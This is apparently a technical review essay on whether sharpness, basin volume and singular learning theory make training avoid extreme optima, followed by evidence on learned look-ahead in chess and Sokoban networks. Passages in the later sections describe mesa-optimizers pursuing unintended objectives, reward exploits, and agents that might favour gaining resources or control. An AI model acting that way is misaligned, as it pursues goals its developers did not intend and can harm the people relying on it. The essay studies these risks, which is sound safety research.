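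Sharpness in the collapsed space still depends on how distance is measured there. Da Silva and colleagues use two rules that both respect the symmetry. For a network whose target is to multiply by $c$, the first rule gives a curvature of $2c^2$, and the second gives 2 for every $c$. "Multiply by 3" is therefore nine times as sharp as "multiply by 1" under the first rule, and equally sharp under the second. They compare choosing a rule to choosing a preconditioner, which rescales an optimiser's steps. Their method removes the ambiguity between different ways of writing the same function, but comparing different functions still requires choosing a rule.

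Miyagawa (2026), in *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization*, uses a repaired measure to prove a bound on the flatness, in the collapsed space, of solutions that fit the training data perfectly and around which small disturbances don't grow on average under SGD. Under further assumptions, this bound limits how fast the network's output can change with its input, and hence how badly it can generalize. The flatness bound held for all 11 stable combinations of learning rate and batch size in a numerical check using a network of 10 hidden neurons and 25 examples.

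However, the theorem applies to SGD in the collapsed space, while ordinary SGD updates the raw weights. The same gradient rule changes the product by a different amount near $(10, 0.1)$ than near $(1, 1)$, even though the product is about 1 in both places, so the product alone doesn't determine how SGD will change it.

A simpler fix keeps ordinary sharpness and adds a penalty for large weights. Increasing $w_1$ makes the loss flatter in that weight's direction but raises the penalty. Because rescalings that reduce one quantity often increase the other, the combination is less sensitive to rescaling than sharpness alone. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) uses this trade-off in its theory of generalization.

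### The coordinates in which training moves

A defender of the volume argument might reply that this objection doesn't matter to an actual training run, because nobody rescales the layers halfway through. The network is initialized in one particular set of coordinates, and the optimiser takes its steps in the same ones.

The two-weight network supports this reply surprisingly well. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the difference $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ never changes, because each gradient step adds the same amount to both squares. The difference is 0 at $(1, 1)$ and 99.99 at $(10, 0.1)$. Training ends with a product of 1, so the starting difference $D$ fixes the final sharpness:

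$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 = \sqrt{D^2 + 4}$$

If the initial weights are drawn from the same normal distribution as before, the chance of ending at a minimum at least as sharp as $(10, 0.1)$ is about 2 in $10^{23}$. Moderate step sizes slightly shrink the difference between the squared weights, which makes the endpoint flatter.

Larger networks have similar conserved quantities. Kunin and colleagues (2021) identified several that follow from the symmetries of common architectures. So although Dinh and colleagues are right that very sharp versions of ordinary solutions exist, training may have almost no chance of reaching them.

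But training still finds the function "multiply by 1" from almost every starting point. It only avoids one awkward setting of the weights that produces it. Someone worried about a harmful behaviour doesn't care which equivalent setting produces it. To show that training can't reach a behaviour, one has to show that it can't reach any of the settings that produce it.

Sometimes the function does impose a minimum sharpness. A two-weight network that multiplies by $c$ has sharpness of at least $2|c|$, so one that multiplies by 50 can't get below 100 however one splits the factor between the weights. For deep linear networks, which have many layers but no ReLUs, Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, split the sharpness of a trained network into the minimum for any perfect solution and an excess that depends on the learning algorithm. To argue from sharpness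 that training won't reach extreme optima, one has to show that this minimum is large for them. Measuring the sharpness of a single unwanted network isn't enough, because some of it may be excess.

The minimum sharpness also depends on the coordinates. With weight normalization, scaling up $v$ can bring the sharpness in $v$ arbitrarily close to zero. Switching from SGD to Adam changes the geometry too. A claim that training can't reach a solution is therefore established only for the training recipe it assumes, and developers often change recipes.

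Even with the coordinates fixed, sharpness can't explain generalization, because the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$ differ in sharpness but generalize identically. Sharpness might still predict how well networks do on new data if their training recipe usually produces similarly balanced layers.

### Does sharpness predict generalization?

An early study by Keskar and colleagues (2017) found that training with large batches of examples led to sharper minima and worse results on new data. Fan and colleagues measured basin volume on MNIST and likewise found that, with the number of training examples fixed, larger batches gave smaller basins and lower test accuracy.

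Jiang and colleagues (2020) trained a large number of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two sets of small images, under many different training settings and found a strong correlation between sharpness and generalization. Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) objected that averaging over so many settings can hide cases where a measure fails, and wanted measures to hold up across different conditions.

Experiments that deliberately change flatness are more persuasive than correlations. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), introduced by Foret and colleagues in 2021, searches for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss. At each step it moves a short way uphill to approximate the worst nearby point, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. SAM improves test accuracy on many tasks. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, it also found larger basins than AdamW, a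 common variant of Adam, but accuracy on MNIST rose only from 97.7% to 97.8% with all the training data, and from 67.5% to 67.8% with a thousandth of it.

SAM's success doesn't show that flatness causes the improvement, because SAM changes the path of training in other ways. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) found that using sharpness on small groups of examples is important to SAM's success, so the flatness of the overall training loss can't be the whole explanation.

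These results come from a time when most tests used small images and convolutional networks. In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of model pairs that sharpness and test error rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A correlation of 1 means the sharper model in every pair has the higher error, and 0 means sharpness is no better than chance at picking the worse model.

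The first experiment used 56 vision transformers trained from scratch on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The models had different training settings, and their test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%. The correlation between sharpness and test error was near zero or negative. Without standardized outputs, the flattest models tended to have the highest error.

The next experiment used 72 versions of CLIP, a model that learned from images paired with text. One was the base model, and the others were fine-tuned from it on ImageNet with different settings. Sharpness didn't identify the best models on ordinary ImageNet photographs. On altered collections, such as sketches, flatter models consistently did worse. Learning rate explains at least part of this, because higher rates went with flatter minima but also disturbed the useful features CLIP had learned from its much larger original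 dataset.

These models may not have trained long enough to reach a minimum, so Andriushchenko and colleagues trained 200 residual networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Sharpness tracked test error well among residual networks with the same data augmentation, but poorly across all the residual networks, with correlations of 0.30 in one comparison and −0.36 in another. A correlation of 0.30 means that the sharper model has the higher test error in about 65% of pairs. For the transformers, one version of the sharpness measure had a correlation of −0.68, so the sharper model had the lower test error in about 84% of pairs.

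A toy model studied by Andriushchenko and colleagues helps explain why the sign can change. The model multiplies pairs of weights to get the coefficients of a linear formula. With suitable scaling, its average adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while its worst-case sharpness equals the largest absolute value. A small sum is a good indicator of generalization when the true formula has only a few non-zero coefficients, but a small maximum is a better one when the coefficients are all similar in size. The best measure therefore depends on the data, and no single definition of flatness will predict generalization everywhere.

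Da Silva and colleagues suspected that earlier measures had failed on transformers because of the symmetries in attention. In 2025 they reported that geodesic sharpness, which removes those symmetries, gave stronger correlations than any measure they knew of, on vision and language models. On 72 fine-tuned CLIP models, the correlation was about −0.7 under both distance rules, compared with −0.41 for adaptive sharpness. The negative sign means that the *sharper* models tended to generalize better, which is the opposite of what the flat-minimum argument predicts. The CLIP and BERT models in these studies have roughly a hundred million weights, so it would be risky to extend either result to the largest language models of 2026.

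### From "unintended" to "sharp"

People often apply the volume argument to extreme optima through a chain of three associations: an unintended solution has learned the wrong thing, so it should generalize badly; solutions that generalize badly are sharp; and sharp solutions occupy little volume and are hard to find. The correlation studies undermine the second association, between bad generalization and sharpness.

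Andriushchenko and colleagues' experiment with BERT, an early language model, comes closest to testing the chain directly. They took 50 networks that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The networks differed only in their random seeds and did about equally well on ordinary test sentences. But on the part of HANS, a test set for detecting reliance on superficial cues, where the cue is shared vocabulary, their error rates ranged from about 45% to 95%. A network with 95% error has learned something its trainers didn't want, and ordinary testing wouldn't reveal it.

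Sharpness barely distinguished these networks from the better ones. No correlation exceeded 0.04, so the sharper of two networks was the worse one at most 52% of the time. This result is better evidence about unintended solutions than ordinary test error, because all the networks did well on the task as the trainers measured it. It is still limited evidence about extreme optima, because relying on shared vocabulary is a mundane shortcut.

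Sharpness also depends on parts of the training setup that are unrelated to the goal a network learns. Higher learning rates tend to go with lower adaptive sharpness, and Xu and colleagues got sharper solutions from several architectures by making label noise uneven across outputs. Sharpness alone therefore doesn't show that a network learned the wrong goal, because a network that learned the right one might also be sharp due to its learning rate.

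A defender of the volume argument can still reasonably reply that all 50 BERT networks came from ordinary training, so comparing them can't reveal much about solutions that training never finds, which could be far sharper. Fan and colleagues did find smaller basins in networks trained on extra, mislabelled images, and extra images amounting to only about 3% of the original training set were enough to produce this effect.

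But those networks had to memorize wrong answers, and a system that makes molecular smiley faces wouldn't have to. To show that such a system occupies a small volume, one would have to compare the total weighted volumes of intended and unintended behaviours at equal training loss, counting every set of weights that produces each behaviour and is likely under the initialization.

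## Singular learning theory and the volume of degenerate minima

The product of widths fails to measure a basin's volume at degenerate minima, where the Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue. These minima are normal in deep learning because the rescalings of a ReLU network and the symmetries of attention always leave some directions flat.

Dropping the flat directions, or replacing each zero curvature with a small positive number, doesn't reliably give the right basin volume. For example, the loss $w^4$ has zero curvature at $w=0$, but it still rises on both sides and stays below a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ only for $w$ between about −0.032 and 0.032. Substituting a curvature of 0.0001 gives ±0.14, and substituting 0.01 gives ±0.014. No single substitute is right at every tolerance, because cutting the tolerance 10,000-fold makes a quadratic basin 100 times narrower but this one only 10 times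 narrower.

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, starts from how fast the volume shrinks. Under fairly general smoothness conditions, as the tolerance $e$ goes to zero,

$$V(e) \sim c\,e^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{e}\right)^{m-1}$$

The *learning coefficient* $\lambda$ is the exponent that sets how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. When it is small, the volume shrinks slowly, and more settings of the weights stay within a tight tolerance. The *multiplicity* $m$ is a whole number that adds a slowly growing logarithmic factor when it is greater than 1. The constant $c$ accounts for the remaining factors. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) apply the formula to a small ball around one solution, where the exponent is called the *local learning coefficient*, or LLC.

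For the bowl $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of area $\pi e$, so $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 1$. A bowl that curves upwards in all $N$ directions has $\lambda = N/2$, the largest value a minimum can have. For $w^4$, the low-loss region has length $2e^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$, half the value for a parabola in one weight.

Now take the loss $(w_1w_2)^2$ on the square from −1 to 1. It is zero along both axes, and the low-loss region is a cross whose arms widen towards the centre. Its area is

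$$4\sqrt{e}\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{1}{e}\right)$$

so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. At $e = 10^{-6}$ the disc has an area of about $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ and the cross about 0.032, some 10,000 times more. The Hessian at the centre of the cross is all zeros, so it can't distinguish this loss from one that is zero everywhere.

Up to a factor of two, this is the loss of the earlier two-weight network when its target is to multiply by 0 instead of 1. With both weights drawn from a standard normal distribution, about 22% of draws give a product within 0.1 of 0, and 2.7% give a product within 0.1 of 1, a ratio of 8. At a tolerance of 0.001, the figures are 0.51% and 0.027%, a ratio of 19. Both functions have $\lambda = 1/2$, but the ratio keeps growing as the tolerance narrows because the solutions for "multiply by 0" cross at a point.

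Lau and colleagues also connect $\lambda$ to description length. Halving an already small tolerance adds about $\lambda$ bits to the description, so $2\lambda$ works as an effective number of weights. They prove that a smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse leaves the LLC unchanged, which answers much of the objection about reparameterization. In the two-weight network that multiplies by 1, the LLC is 1/2 at both $(1, 1)$ and $(10, 0.1)$, although the sharpness differs 50-fold.

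However, everything the LLC ignores ends up in $c$, which can be enormous. The two basins whose volumes differed by a factor of $10^{4321}$ have the same $\lambda$. If the narrower basin's $\lambda$ were lower by 50, its volume would match the wider basin's only at tolerances below about $10^{-86}$, which no training run will reach. To compare unrelated networks at ordinary tolerances, Scherlis and Belrose measure the volume itself rather than the exponent.

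### When lower loss outweighs volume

Watanabe's free energy formula combines volume with loss. The *free energy* $F$ of a region is the negative logarithm of its probability under the Bayesian posterior, up to a constant, so regions with lower free energy are more probable.

The formula is easy to get roughly. With $n$ examples and an average loss of $L$ at the minimum, the probability of weights at the minimum carries a factor of $e^{-nL}$. Weights whose average loss is higher by much more than $1/n$ add almost nothing. What counts is therefore the volume within a tolerance of about $1/n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\lambda}$ if one ignores the multiplicity. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives

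$$F \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

with natural logarithms. The first term grows in proportion to the number of examples and the second far more slowly.

Suppose a complex solution has an average loss lower by $\delta$ than a simple one, and a learning coefficient higher by $\Delta$. The complex solution becomes the more probable of the two once

$$n\,\delta > \Delta \log n$$

With a loss gap of 0.01 and a $\lambda$ gap of 50, the crossover is at about $n = 54{,}500$. The switch is abrupt. At 50,000 examples the simple solution is still about $6 \times 10^{17}$ times as probable as the complex one, and at 60,000 the complex solution is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ times as probable as the simple one. Researchers call this a Bayesian phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

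In this theory, an extreme optimum that scores better on the training objective by any fixed amount per example will eventually dominate, however narrow it is, but a smaller volume delays this. If the loss gap is only 0.001, the crossover moves to about 671,000 examples. The neglected constant $c$ can add to the delay, as when a gap of 0.01 needed about a million examples to offset a $10^{4321}$ advantage in volume.

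The volume argument still applies when an extreme solution and the intended one score equally well in training. The solution with the lower $\lambda$ is favoured, and its lead grows with more data. This is reassuring only if the intended solution has the lower $\lambda$, which the formula does not guarantee. If the extreme solution has both the lower $\lambda$ and the better score, it is favoured without delay.

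### A mouse that learns in stages

Watanabe's formula is about predicting data, but arguments about extreme optima usually concern agents that maximise a reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the formula to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with *regret*, the gap between the best achievable average reward and the agent's average reward. The probability of a setting of the weights is then proportional to its initial probability times $\exp(-nG_n)$, where $G_n$ is the regret estimated from $n$ episodes.

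Estimating it takes some care because an agent's own behaviour generates its data. Episodes that it collected with earlier weights don't show how often the current weights would lead to the same events. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by weighting each episode by the ratio of its probability under the weights they are evaluating to its probability under the weights that produced it. They then prove a free energy formula with regret in place of loss, and the critical number of episodes $n^*$ satisfies

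$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\text{gap in } \lambda}{\text{gap in regret}}$$

The proof assumes that no possible episode earns more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions), but it fails if chance can raise an episode's reward above that expected value. At a local minimum that isn't the best overall, the theorem also needs a condition on the variance, which one has to check case by case. The intermediate stages of training would be minima of this kind, so the theorem applies more securely to the end of training than to the middle.

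The experiment used a mouse in a grid of 11 by 11 open cells, with a piece of cheese in one of them. The mouse received a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$ for each extra step, so shorter routes earned more reward. The cheese was in a random cell in a fraction $\alpha$ of episodes and in the top-left corner in the rest. A network with 15 convolutional layers controlled the mouse and learned by REINFORCE, a basic method that makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Since there are only 14,520 states, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the regret exactly.

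They studied one setting most closely, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\gamma = 0.98$, and trained 25 networks from different random seeds. In 23 of them, they detected all three of these stages:

| Stage | What the mouse does | Mean estimated LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, going through the cheese if it lies on a shortest route | 126 | 47 |
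| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The regret and the LLC both stay roughly level within a stage. Between stages, the regret falls sharply while the LLC jumps. The formula predicts this order, from simple policies with high regret to complex policies with low regret.

Elliott and colleagues tested for a linear relation between the estimated LLC and the regret and rejected it ($p \approx 0.0001$), so the LLC is not just the regret with its sign flipped. The overall size of the weights doesn't explain the LLC either, because the weights grow throughout training without any steps. Late in stage 3, the LLC drifts down although the policy barely changes, which suggests that training is settling on a simpler way to represent the same behaviour.

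They also estimated the LLC using only levels with the cheese in the corner. The mouse has zero regret on those levels in both stage 2 and stage 3, so its score stays the same when it moves from one stage to the other. The LLC estimate often spiked or changed slope at that transition, although these estimates were much noisier. This is promising for detecting changes in what a network has learned when its score stays the same.

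The timing of the transitions is weaker evidence. Elliott and colleagues fitted a formula for the number of gradient steps between stages 1 and 2:

$$\text{steps} \approx -180 + 688\,\alpha + \frac{15.1}{1-\gamma}$$

The formula matches the observed times to within about 9%, but its coefficients come from fitting those times, not from measured values of $\lambda$ and regret. Elliott and colleagues also expected a larger $\alpha$ to strengthen the incentive to leave stage 1, but in the fitted formula a larger $\alpha$ makes the mouse leave later. Networks skipped stage 2 entirely when $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha$ was 0.6 or 0.7. The experiment supports the predicted order but hasn't confirmed the predicted crossover.

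Elliott and colleagues' conclusion about AI safety is nearly the opposite of the usual reassurance from volume. The policy the designers presumably want, going to the cheese, has the lowest regret and the highest complexity. Stopping training at stage 2 would produce a mouse that heads for the corner. A simpler, worse-scoring policy can hide the intended one until there is enough data. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same might happen with reward exploits, and with agents trained in many environments. Gaining resources or control could be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, so Bayesian learning might favour it even at a higher regret. They have no experiment on this, but the logic is sound, because a volume penalty counts against complex solutions whether or not anyone wants them.

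### Estimating the coefficient in real networks

Computing $\lambda$ exactly means finding new coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of powers, which is generally intractable for a neural network. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an algorithm that always finishes for polynomials in two variables, but exact methods are still far from handling networks with millions of weights.

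Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by disturbing the weights and recording how much the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\left(\text{average loss near } w^* - \text{loss at } w^*\right)$$

The average is over weights near the solution $w^*$, drawn with probability proportional to $\exp(-nL/\log n)$. For a single weight with loss $w^{2k}$, the formula gives the correct value, $1/(2k)$, which is 1/2 for a parabola and 1/4 for $w^4$. The samples come from noisy gradient steps (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics) that start at $w^*$, with an extra pull back towards $w^*$ to keep them nearby.

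Deep linear networks provide the best check on the method because mathematicians have worked out their learning coefficients exactly. The estimates by Lau and colleagues matched these values in networks of up to 100 million weights. No exact values are available for the networks people use in practice. Lau and colleagues say they can't calibrate their estimates for ResNet18, an image classifier, and that such estimates are mainly useful for comparing closely related models.

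Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, compared five samplers on deep linear networks of a similar size. The most accurate was a version of Langevin dynamics that adapts the step size for each weight. They also explain why no existing proof guarantees that these samplers work. The proofs require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, but the loss of a linear network with $N$ layers is a polynomial of degree $2N$. Earlier results show that the basic Langevin sampler diverges when gradients grow faster than linearly. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard it as unexplained that the samplers still give good local estimates.

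In practice the estimates depend on careful tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes from 0.00001 to 0.003 across its five experiments, a 300-fold range. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a study of very small networks, Chen, Lau and colleagues found that a badly chosen step size can let the sampler move to a different solution with lower loss, and they chose step sizes by hand to prevent it. Elliott and colleagues had to watch for the same problem. Each of their estimates covered one small network at one point in its training and used five chains of 6,000 steps with 4,800 levels per step, or 144 million levels in total.

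The absolute values are especially doubtful. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) report in *Almost Bayesian* an LLC of 39.3 for TinyStories-33M, a language model with about 33 million weights that generates children's stories. Taken literally, this means the model has about 79 effective weights. That is hard to believe, and a short sampling run that stays near the solution could easily miss most of the directions that matter. Differences between checkpoints of one network, estimated with the same settings, are more trustworthy. Published uses of the method go up to language models of about 100 million weights, far smaller than today's largest models.

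### Is SGD enough like a Bayesian learner?

The main objection is that networks are usually trained by SGD, not Bayesian learning. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to SGD. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), which is sympathetic to the theory, also acknowledges that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights.

Suppose the two-weight network's target is to multiply by 0, so that volume clusters at the crossing $(0, 0)$, and training starts at $(2, 0.1)$. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ constant, so it ends at about $(2, 0)$, on one arm of the cross. It reaches the crossing only if the two weights start exactly equal in size, which has probability zero. Without noise, the extra volume at the crossing has no effect on where training goes.

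Noise can change this. The post *My impression of singular learning theory* doubted that SGD is drawn to singular points because nobody knew of a mechanism, and Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, has now described a candidate. Imagine a particle on the arm of the cross at distance $X$ from the centre, with random kicks of equal strength in every direction. The kicks keep pushing it a little way up the valley walls. The walls are less steep closer to the centre, so whenever the particle is off the valley floor, the downhill direction points partly towards the centre. Averaged over many kicks, the resulting drift is

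$$-\frac{1}{X}$$

The pull therefore grows without bound as the particle approaches the crossing, and in the limit of small learning rates the crossing traps it. Larsson finds the same tendency for a very general class of losses. The particle should move from less singular parts of the zero-loss set to more singular ones and end in the most singular part it can reach without leaving the set.

That last restriction matters because a Bayesian posterior can shift its weight between regions with no path between them, but Larsson's particle can't. He also doesn't prove that the process converges to the limiting motion he derives. He assumes that the noise is equally strong in every direction, which isn't true of real SGD, and that the loss is smoother than a ReLU network's. When a network has zero loss on every training example, every example's gradient is also zero, so plain SGD stops moving.

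*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) sets out conditions under which SGD would formally sample from a version of the posterior. The batches must be small compared with the dataset, and the noise must vary slowly across parameter space and be equally strong, or nearly so, in all directions. The learning rate then sets the temperature, with larger steps giving more random movement. The equal-noise condition is the hardest to accept because steeper directions can have stronger noise, as they did in Scherlis and Belrose's quadratic example.

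There is nevertheless some evidence that noisier training leads to lower learning coefficients. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each produced a lower local learning coefficient and better test accuracy, even though the training loss was zero in most runs. We would expect this if noise moves networks towards larger volumes. It also means the strength of the preference for larger volumes depends on choices developers make for other reasons, such as using large batches to train faster.

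Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared SGD with Bayesian sampling more directly. They found that late in training, weights move more slowly than they would under ordinary diffusion, and they model this as diffusion through a porous material, where dead ends slow movement. In their theory, SGD settles into a distorted version of the posterior because some regions with high posterior probability are hard to reach. To test this, they trained many identical small networks on a toy classification problem and clustered the solutions. SGD ended in one cluster more often than expected from the approximate posterior. After they corrected for accessibility, the two distributions almost matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009.

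The match is less impressive than that number suggests, because the correction depends on a length scale chosen by checking how well different values made theory and experiment agree. The posterior was also approximated with the same kind of sampler that lacks guarantees, and the theory doesn't fully cover Adam. The finding that the raw distributions differed is probably more robust, and it is evidence against inferring the chance of reaching a solution directly from its volume.

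Most of the remaining evidence comes from studies of how training moves through stages. Chen and colleagues studied small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. Elliott and colleagues credit them with confirming Bayesian phase transitions in these models and finding that ordinary training also moves between plateaus, with the loss falling as the LLC rises. Chen and colleagues proposed that each jump in training has a Bayesian counterpart, in which the posterior shifts between the same two regions. Hoogland and colleagues (2025) later reported stages with rising LLC in transformers trained on language, which makes it less likely that the pattern is limited to toy models.

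But a learner doesn't have to be Bayesian to learn simple behaviour first. Another hypothesis is that SGD moves from one saddle point to the next, slowing down near each because the gradient there is tiny, and learns a more complicated part of the task each time it escapes. This would also make loss fall and complexity rise in steps. To separate the two explanations, one could measure the loss and LLC on both sides of a jump, calculate the critical amount of data from the free energy formula, and check whether training jumps at about that point. If it jumps much later, or never, the cause is a missing path or too little noise, and a prediction based on volume alone would have been wrong.

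## The view that extreme outcomes come from search inside the network

Singular learning theory and the arguments before it are about where training ends in parameter space. People who reject premise 3 look instead at what the trained network computes, because a learned search could pick an extreme plan even if the weights lie in a wide, ordinary basin.

One of Yudkowsky's examples shows how a single stage that ranks options can be enough to produce an extreme outcome. An agent has to fill a cauldron and accepts any plan that is very likely to work. Adding four buckets of water and flooding the workplace both pass this test. The agent could flood the workplace if the earlier stage that suggests plans ranked flooding highest by some measure.

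### Optimizers that training produces

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, gave the best-known account of how training could produce a learned search. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't show that a system is an optimizer, since a bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through weights. If the network it produces also searches, they call that network a *mesa-optimizer* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

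Programmers write the training objective but not the mesa-objective. An agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red might learn to plan routes to red things. In a building with blue doors, it would competently find its way to red objects instead of the doors. Hubinger and colleagues warned that a network's search could also lead it to "extremal actions outside the scope of its intended behavior".

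They expected varied tasks to favour learned search, and used a simple model to show why. Measure optimization in bits, where one bit halves the set of policies still in the running. Training has $P$ bits to spend and must prepare the network for $K$ situations, each of which needs its own policy. A search that contributes $x$ bits in whatever situation comes up costs $f(x)$ bits to install, and the rest of the budget is spread over all $K$ situations. Each situation therefore gets

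$$\frac{P - f(x)}{K} + x$$

One more bit of search is worth installing if doing so takes fewer than $K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of situations. This limit rises from one bit with one situation to a thousand bits with a thousand. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes questionable assumptions. The most doubtful is that every situation needs a completely separate policy. Real tasks overlap, and one good heuristic can serve many of them.

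Their other argument is about compression. A general procedure for solving mazes takes fewer bits to describe than every turn through a long maze, so a training process biased toward short descriptions might find the procedure even with only one maze to train on. This is a difficulty for the volume argument, which relies on the same bias toward simple functions to keep training away from extreme solutions, because the bias may also favour an internal search procedure that finds them.

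However, a penalty on running time would favour ready-made heuristics over search. Gradient descent may also fail to reach search, because it needs a path of fairly steady improvement and a partly built search algorithm may be useless. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues had no example of a mesa-optimizer arising by itself, and expected that producing one would take an artificial setup.

### Choosing the best of many

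Suppose a network generates candidate plans, scores each one and outputs the best. If the scores are normally distributed, the best score is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean for 10 candidates, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. A single random plan has less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring 4.9 standard deviations or more above the mean.

Now change the weights a little, so that every candidate gets a new score with a correlation of 0.99 to its old one. The network may well choose a different plan. Among a million candidates the top two are only about 0.2 standard deviations apart on average, and the change typically shifts the difference between two scores by about as much. But the new choice is still extreme by the old standard. For normally distributed scores with correlation $\rho$,

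$$\text{expected old score of the new choice} = \rho \times \text{expected best score}$$

At $\rho = 0.99$ this falls only from 4.86 to about 4.81. Even at $\rho = 0.5$, a drastic change to the scorer, it is 2.43, which about one random plan in 130 reaches.

So a computation that tolerates imprecise weights can find a very rare plan. If the training loss depends on how well the chosen plan scores, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, so the minimum counts as flat.

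The weights needn't fix $N$ either. Suppose the network compares 10 plans at a time during training and a million after release, because someone lets it run longer. Its expected best score rises from 1.5 to 4.9 without any change to the weights. The volume of its basin, measured on the training loss, also stays the same, so we can't use it to detect the difference.

A plan with a high score isn't necessarily an extreme optimum, because the designers might be delighted with it. But choosing plans by score also shifts every feature correlated with the score. If smaller smiles tend to score higher, with a correlation of −0.5 between size and score, the best of 10 plans has smiles 0.8 standard deviations smaller than average, and the best of a million has smiles 2.4 standard deviations smaller. This is a small version of Russell's observation about unconstrained features.

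The figures depend on the scores being normally distributed and the candidates being independent. With exponentially distributed scores, which have a fatter upper tail, the best of a million would average 13.4 standard deviations above the mean. A real network's candidates would probably resemble one another, so a million of them might be equivalent to only a few thousand independent ones.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

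The best evidence on whether trained networks contain anything like this comes from games. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the tree search and studied the network that proposes moves. This network takes one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. To find positions where rules of thumb wouldn't be enough, they selected about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version didn't.

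They ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, then copied the internal values for one square from the altered run into the original, a technique called activation patching. If the output changes a lot, the network was using what it had stored there. The square where the third move of the solution would land, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, mattered unusually much. Patching this square in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's landing square, the most sensitive of the other squares averaged only 0.55.

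Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple model that reads information from a network's internal values. It predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a randomly initialized copy of the network. The patching result is stronger evidence, because a probe can detect information that the network never uses.

These experiments followed a single line of play. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which would make it a search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) partly addresses this with evidence that the network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative sequences, though how far it does so varies a lot between positions.

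A network can find a good move and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined 8,648 puzzles in which Leela had the right move at some intermediate layer but ended with a different one. The look-ahead seemed to work normally in these puzzles. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases Leela's final choice was a quiet move. Leela has a second output that estimates who will win, and in 97.0% of the puzzles that output favoured the move Leela had dropped. When the researchers made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

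They also found that the training objective would have put an average of 93.1% of the probability on the correct move, so the objective didn't cause the mistakes. They happened because cautious habits that work in most games had outweighed the look-ahead.

This is mildly reassuring, since similar habits might stop a more capable system from acting on a bizarre plan that its own search found. But the full engine recovers the lost moves when its tree search runs for long enough. Developers have an obvious reason to add an outer search like this, because it improves play.

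### Plans in a box-pushing game

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes until each one is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network called DRC, which learned the game by reinforcement learning without a built-in model of the rules.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to read where the agent would later walk and which way it would push boxes. They then used the probes to write a different plan into the network, with a needlessly long route. When they changed the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of the levels built for this test and pushed a box the long way in 80.6% of a second set. With random changes of a similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The agent's own plans also became more accurate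 when it had extra time before its first move. They seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several parts developed at once.

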